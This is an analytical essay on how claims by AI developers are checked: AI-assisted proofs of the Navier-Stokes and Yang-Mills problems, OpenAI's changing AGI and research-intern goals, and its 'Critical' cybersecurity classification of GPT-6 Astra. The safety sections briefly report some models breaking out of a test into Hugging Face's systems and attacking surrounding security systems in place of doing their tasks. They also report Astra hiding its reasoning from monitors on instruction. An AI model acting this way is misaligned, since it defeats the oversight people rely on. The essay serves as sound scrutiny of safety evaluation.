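On November 20 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that a moving fluid can blow up with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the strategy. With heavy use of AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version. The result OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier did not establish blowup without an outside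 force.

A proof can pass the checker before anybody understands it. Tao considers the no-force paper readable but says it still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was enormous and, when released, existed only in Lean. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians said in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) that they were not learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution. This doesn't undermine OpenAI's claim, because the prize criterion requires a proof, but it matters to people who hoped a solution would explain how fluids behave.

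### An expert committee: Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe forces between subatomic particles, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. They have used it successfully for decades without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Jaffe and Witten set out the official Millennium problem in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. A solver must construct the theory rigorously and prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

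On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of existence. The proof left the mass gap open, so OpenAI had solved half of the prize problem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds". According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the shepherds were to understand and verify the proofs, explain them, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to release the material.

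A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, assessed OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem. Jaffe had co-written the official problem, so he was well placed to judge whether OpenAI had met it. In November the committee accepted the proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles such as quarks.

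Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first proved formally was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

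OpenAI had also announced results on quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and on extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee had not finished assessing these by November 25, so its acceptance covered only part of the announcement.

Out of caution, the committee withheld the proof while checking it, which caused a separate dispute. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were pressing for publication and that 1,147 pages would remain unreleased even after the Lean version came out. The committee started publishing the Lean proof the following week. On November 25 it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed.

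Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was useful because it lets experts publish a proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. But they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. In the meantime, other mathematicians had been unable to check a result that was already publicly known.

### What the developer still decides

Each way of judging limited the developer's control over a different part of the claim.

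| Method | Decided outside the developer | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Official Olympiad grading | The problems, the points and the medal cutoff | Whether to enter, and how to describe the result |
| FrontierMath | The problems, the answer key and when to call a tier saturated | Which models to offer for testing, and when |
| Lean | Whether the proof follows from its definitions | The problem, the formal statement, the release date and the credit |
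| Yang–Mills committee | Whether the theorem matches the claim, and when to release the proof | The problem, the first announcement and which experts to approach |

OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes partly because of early success on a related problem. Its agents began with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. After about 100 agents had solved a problem about frictionless fluids, described by the Euler equations, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Failures on other problems don't make a proof less convincing, whereas a match score is less convincing if it was picked from many attempts. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the system succeeds unless the developer also reports its failures.

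Credit is harder to check than correctness. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster had announced results with Alpöge on closely related problems, including a blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI acknowledged that a rumor about the pair had prompted its effort, and it recognized their priority on that Euler result. It said it had not seen their work but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

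Lean cannot settle this dispute, because a formal proof contains no record of where its ideas came from. A committee can at least compare a proof with earlier papers. The Yang–Mills committee did so and concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the work its construction builds on. For Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine found that both teams had relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story.

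## Changing the definition of the goal: artificial general intelligence and the research intern

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians could compare it with a problem description that an outside institute had published 26 years earlier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, though it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI has used several definitions since 2018, and for years its contract with Microsoft depended on when it reached AGI. In 2025 it added a nearer goal, the automated research intern, which it defined later.

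### AGI in the charter and the contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It did not explain how to count economically valuable work or who would count it. This omission hardly mattered in a mission statement, but it mattered more from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that two companies signing such an agreement need a more concrete definition than the charter's.

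The news site The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had made an undisclosed agreement the previous year, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This gave the criterion a number, but it now measured profit rather than ability. A company might earn that much from a product that does one job very well, while a system that outperformed people at most jobs might earn less if competitors sold something similar. The test did protect Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights just by calling its latest model AGI.

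OpenAI (2025) announced a new procedure on October 28, 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the answer:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
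- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's programming interface until AGI.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before. OpenAI still stood to gain from one. The panel would make the final decision, but OpenAI controlled the timing because the panel would only verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. The announcement did not include the definition the panel would use.

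In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged. On April 27 they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Information Age quotes a more cautious remark, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI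 to around the time of Astra's release, and perhaps to Astra itself.

He was giving a personal opinion at a product launch, not making a formal declaration for OpenAI. If Willison's reading of the April contract is right, the opinion also had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. OpenAI did formally classify Astra that week as "critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's Sarah Friar was milder in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), calling Astra "a major step forward in AI capability". Chief executive Sam Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or close.

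Brockman's best argument was that Astra could operate a computer, working through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. This is relevant to the charter's definition because much paid work consists of such tasks. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that "AGI has arrived", but Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits from enthusiasm about AI.

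Brockman also announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which players get no instructions and must work out the goal by exploring. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI differently from OpenAI's charter, as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize considered Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

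Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. This is a good objection to the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but the charter never required it to. A system could fail at something children find easy and still outperform adults at most paid work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the charter's definition. Which work counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so the definition contains a value judgment. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, and smarter at what. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition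 is a better reason to withhold judgment than to conclude that Astra is not AGI, and it counts equally against Brockman's conclusion that it is.

OpenAI still had an incentive to announce AGI after the contract clause ended. Walsh thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### From "intern-level" assistant to research intern

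On September 6, three days after the Astra launch, OpenAI described its progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Willison said, "I think it's their new AGI." OpenAI gave dates for this program from the start. On the day it announced the expert panel in 2025, Altman said on a livestream that it was "plausible" OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

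The date was the only precise part of the first goal, and "intern-level" could mean many things. By March 2026 the goal was more specific. OpenAI wanted an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026).

The September announcement described the intern as a system that could do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks had therefore been public for about six months, and OpenAI did not invent it after seeing the results. The announcement emphasized human direction more than the word "autonomous" had suggested, which is reasonable for an intern, who normally works for somebody else on a problem they did not choose. None of these versions specified how often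 the system had to succeed or how much help it could receive.

### Usage and success

Most of the evidence OpenAI published with the claim shows how much its researchers used AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. Only some of it shows whether the agents could do what the definition requires.

| OpenAI's evidence, September 2026 | What it measures | Bearing on the definition |
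|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Total time that agents spent running | None by itself |
| More than $600 of agent use a day for the median researcher, and over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Usage at OpenAI's public prices | None by itself |
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Research activity | Weak, because computing power also grew |
| Fewer requests to colleagues for technical help | Use of agents for troubleshooting | Some, for one type of task |
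| Success rates that generally rose from January to July | Results of tasks that researchers gave to agents | Direct |
| Human intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | How much steering the agents needed | Direct |

OpenAI's first figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, measures how long the agents ran, not how much they produced. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converted it to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who leaves four agents running for 6.2 hours each reaches that total even if all four fail.

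Spending has the same limitation. It shows that researchers found agents worth using, at least when their employer paid, but a researcher can spend $600 on one difficult task or on hundreds of easy ones.

The decline in requests for help is more informative. Several teams had held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. This suggests that agents had become good at fixing experiments, which is a real and well-defined part of research, but one that may take minutes rather than days.

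The success rates are the most relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could make the agents look better or worse than they were. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

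The written part of OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, although these are the most demanding part of its definition. Its clearest statement about long tasks is that over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day, needed at least one human intervention. Whether this fits the definition depends on the meaning of "under human direction". Choosing the problem and answering a question about it is directing an intern, but a supervisor who notices that the intern has gone wrong and supplies the solution has done part of the work. OpenAI's count of interventions does not separate these kinds of help.

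### The November figures

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18. It included estimates of how often agents succeeded without any intervention, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarized:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

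These figures allow a rough guess about longer tasks. In October, doubling the length of the task multiplied the success rate by 35/46, or about 0.76. If the same ratio held for two more doublings, the rate for tasks of 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days, would be:

35% × 0.76² ≈ 20%

The same calculation with the March figures gives about 4%. A trend based on two points is unreliable, so the true rates could be quite different. If the guess is roughly right, agents could complete some multi-day tasks alone by October but failed at most of them.

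Agents may also have improved less since March than their success rate suggests, because the mix of tasks had changed and researchers may have learned which ones to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If a researcher delegates two checks and eight of these coding tasks, the expected success rate is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 36%. With six checks and four coding tasks, it rises to about 57%, although the agent is no better at either kind of task.

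Usage also kept growing, and by October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day. Average running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This is strong evidence that the agents were useful, but the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

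### Outside tests of research ability

The evaluation organization METR gives AI models tasks that people have also attempted. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

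Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is a little over three working days, so it supports OpenAI's claim better than OpenAI's own figures do. METR also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Projecting that trend back to September 6 gives:

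27 / 2^(2.5/3.6) ≈ 17 hours

This is about two working days, and OpenAI's unreleased models may have been ahead of the public ones.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum post by ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that different assumptions barely changed the doubling time but changed the horizons much more. If the people who set METR's reference times were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

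Public models succeeded half the time on METR's 27-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of real two-to-four-hour tasks without help. One likely reason for this gap is that METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, while researchers often delegate work that depends on unfamiliar internal code or on preferences they have not written down. Researchers also intervene to save time, so some tasks that an agent would have finished alone are counted as assisted.

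Models did worse on METR's tests of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. These failures matter less for the intern, since inventing a useful evaluation is not a well-defined task. But OpenAI lists writing evaluations among the steps of its own research, so an intern that cannot design them can do only part of the job.

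Other inventive tasks are harder to classify. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a new training method that beats the current one by a stated amount. The goal is precise because the gain can be measured, but the method is unknown. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether a well-defined task needs only a clear goal or also a known method. If a clear goal is enough, OpenAI's definition covers this task. Otherwise, the task belongs to the researcher OpenAI hopes to have by 2028.

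METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. These estimates are closer to what people want to know about automated research than running time or spending, but outsiders can check little of them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

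### What would have counted as failure?

OpenAI never said publicly what result would count as missing its research intern goal, so whether it has met the goal depends on how one completes the definition. By contrast, when it set out to beat top professionals at the 2018 Dota 2 tournament, two defeats showed within days that it had failed.

If "can carry out" means that the system has done it at least once, the goal was almost impossible to miss, because even a system that failed 99 of 100 multi-day tasks would qualify. If it means that the system usually succeeds with as much help as it needs, OpenAI may well have met the goal, but a much weaker system might also have met it if its supervisor did the hard parts. If an intern must finish at least half of its multi-day tasks without someone stepping in, OpenAI had probably not met the goal in September, since even in October its agents managed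 only 35% on tasks of a day or less.

The claim is therefore reasonable for technical work with a clear goal and a supervisor close by. OpenAI's evidence does not show that its agents could reliably do several days of research alone, though its definition did not strictly require that. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the intervention rate, which weakens its announcement, and for warning that its measurements were preliminary.

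OpenAI could have set a stricter test in early 2026 by drawing 100 multi-day tasks at random from its researchers' plans, fixing the amount of help allowed, and announcing that success on fewer than 50 would mean failure. Random selection would have stopped researchers from picking the tasks that suited the agents, and people who had not built the system could have graded the results.

OpenAI can still do this for its next goal, the automated AI researcher due by March 2028. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Grading will be harder because there is no answer key for a good research question. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress", but it has not said how much human input the goal allows.

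## Declaring a capability threshold crossed

On September 1, 2026, five days before announcing its research intern, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the higher of two levels in its safety framework. It was the first OpenAI model to be classified at that level. The declaration gave OpenAI new duties as well as publicity, but the company had again written the criterion, run most of the tests and chosen the date.

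### From a harm scenario to a score

OpenAI judged Astra under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could plausibly lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

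In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to a novice with basic technical training who is trying to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI cannot measure this directly, so it tests the model with sets of questions about laboratory work. For each set, it chooses an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have crossed the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the following scores for Astra.

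| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide what a model knows, so the last column adjusts for refusals. This adjustment decides the result in the third row. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI also counted 16 refusals or partial answers as correct. Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach 80%. It was right on 38 of the other 44 questions, so it would probably have reached 80% unless those 16 were much harder.

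OpenAI's staff put such results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the group does not have to follow the scores. A second report covers the safeguards, and the group advises on whether they are good enough.

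### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair and can decide without the group, so the group can object to a release but cannot stop it. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

When Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025, its policy gave the final determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but these powers do not extend to the classification itself.

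Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, responsible for declaring a threshold crossed, instead of a named executive. It also included "alert thresholds", test results meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. These let a developer act without having to claim that the model is already dangerous. That year, the company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the dangerous level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

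### From "cannot rule out" to release

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. The second condition is that the model can invent and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

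OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of August 6, after a few days of internal testing, and published it the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level. The classification was precautionary, since OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

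OpenAI announced its firm determination on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It declined to give a release date that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model on September 3, along with the system card, which contained most of the detailed evidence. Outsiders therefore had 27 days' notice that Astra might be Critical, but no time to examine the full evidence before the public could use the model.

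### Matching the evidence to the words

OpenAI combined automated tests with assessments by its own experts and by Irregular, an outside security company.

| Evidence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in one browser component | 100% | The flaws were already public |
| 20 newer flaws in the same component | Far more successes than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, plus two zero-days | One component, and only high-severity flaws |
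| Assessments by OpenAI's experts | Working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Whether two systems stand for "many" |
| Irregular's main test of real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |

The perfect score is the weakest evidence in the table. Astra reached it even at the lowest effort setting, so the benchmark is saturated. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to succeed. OpenAI therefore built the second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The two zero-days Astra found along the way are even stronger evidence, because nobody could have published the answer.

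"All severity levels" could mean that a model must demonstrate exploits at every level, or only that it is capable of them at every level. The 20 newer flaws were all high-severity, so they satisfy only the second, looser reading. That reading is sensible because a model that can exploit severe flaws in well-protected software is dangerous whether or not anyone has tested it on minor ones.

The word "many" is a bigger problem. OpenAI's experts supervised several long assessments, and the system card gives results for two hardened systems. Even if OpenAI had picked two such systems at random and Astra had beaten both, Astra's true success rate could still be as low as about 22%, because a model with that rate would beat both about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Irregular's results cover a wider range of targets, with zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But in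 Irregular's tests, Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have gotten better results from the model by running it at its highest effort setting with up to 64 copies working together. The system card does not explain the difference.

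OpenAI tested the "without human intervention" condition more carefully. Its experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer it. Astra produced its first browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then realized that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its work to the public release, which took another 12 hours. That request corrected a mistake in the test and did not help Astra solve the problem, though a strict reader could count it as intervention.

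There is less evidence on the second condition, which concerns complete attacks. In Irregular's simulations of long operations, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios and in 59% of all attempts. The simulations were sandboxed, and the card does not describe how well the targets were defended. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met, but its summary refers to unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems", which matches the first condition.

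The results show convincingly that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in serious software on its own, but they fall somewhat short of showing this for many hardened systems. If OpenAI were claiming to have completed a grand challenge, a critic could fairly object that it had declared success too early. For a dangerous capability, declaring too early is safer than declaring too late, because a developer that waited for proof on dozens of systems would be handling a dangerous model under weaker safeguards until then.

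### What OpenAI paused

If a model reaches the Critical level, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so when it classified Astra.

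OpenAI slowed its work in August without halting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the September 1 announcement describe what happened to each part of that work.

| Activity | August 2026 | By early September |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | Two-week pause, now over | Continued under stricter controls |
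| The largest planned training run | On hold | Restarted August 28 |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued | Continued, with some experimental runs held back |
| Work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Paused | Paused until it complied |
| Public release | Delayed | September 3, with limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

The two-week pause followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so it is poor evidence of what a "cannot rule out" finding alone would have led OpenAI to do. The clearest effects of that finding were the stricter rules for Astra. OpenAI suspended work that did not meet them and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

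Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt depends on when the instruction took effect. If it took effect on August 7, OpenAI broke it, since smaller training runs continued. But on that date OpenAI had said only that the model might be Critical, and the framework requires "extreme caution" and additional safeguards, not a halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach that level. By September 1, when OpenAI firmly determined that the model was Critical, it also considered its new safeguards sufficient. On this reading, the halt never applied, because OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without safeguards it judged adequate.

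This is reasonable if OpenAI did finish the protections first, and it deserves credit for publishing its suspicion within a day and accepting delays. But the instruction does little to restrict a developer that chooses when to make its own determination. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, meant for future versions of Astra, four days before declaring the threshold crossed. A less scrupulous developer could keep a model at "cannot rule out" for months while continuing development.

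It is also debatable whether OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard. It had described many controls in public and recorded more in an internal report, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the framework was still under revision. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered only initial guidelines for the safety arguments that OpenAI thought every major training run should have, and said the company was still working on a framework for them.

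### Deciding that the safeguards are enough

Even after Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI could release it if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a condition with no numerical definition. The advisory group made a recommendation, and leadership decided that the safeguards met the condition.

One of OpenAI's measurements shows why the phrase needs judgment. On a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

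1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts at misuse are not independent, and the model's refusals are only one of the safeguards. OpenAI also used programs that block dangerous requests, watched for suspicious accounts, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The refusal rate therefore cannot show whether the whole system is safe enough, and OpenAI published no estimate of the remaining risk.

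OpenAI also worried that Astra might cause harm even without a malicious user, so it gave models very difficult tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to warn that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. OpenAI had disclosed in the original card that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning from monitors when instructed to.

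OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI published no classification of Astra for one kind of danger, loss of human control. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it would comply with new laws, including one in California. That document promises a risk tier for each new model in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that Astra's system card contained no such tiers. The group alleges that this broke the law. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied, and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach.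 But the older framework has no tracked category for loss of control, so OpenAI's choice of framework also determined which risks it publicly classified.

### Anthropic's precautionary activation

Anthropic faced a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, required stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological and similar weapons, particularly by people with modest resources and expertise. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3, but it activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

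OpenAI's August statement about Astra was also precautionary, but OpenAI made a firm determination within a month. Anthropic remained uncertain, and in February 2026 it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But it cannot argue strongly that the risk is high either, because a quick test is much more informative when a model fails it than when a model passes. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that can might still be little help to a novice, who also needs materials, equipment,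 practice, and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model would give a novice dangerous help. A dangerous model passes the quick test 99% of the time, and a harmless but well-read model passes it 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52%

If it fails, the chance becomes:

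(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but the same applies to any test that nearly all capable models pass. A failure would reassure the developer, but a pass would barely change its estimate of whether the model is dangerous. Raising the pass mark helps only if dangerous models do better on the harder questions than harmless models with broad knowledge.

Trials in which novices attempt real laboratory tasks, with and without a model, test more directly what the threshold describes. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a finding of little danger would apply to a model its developer had already replaced.

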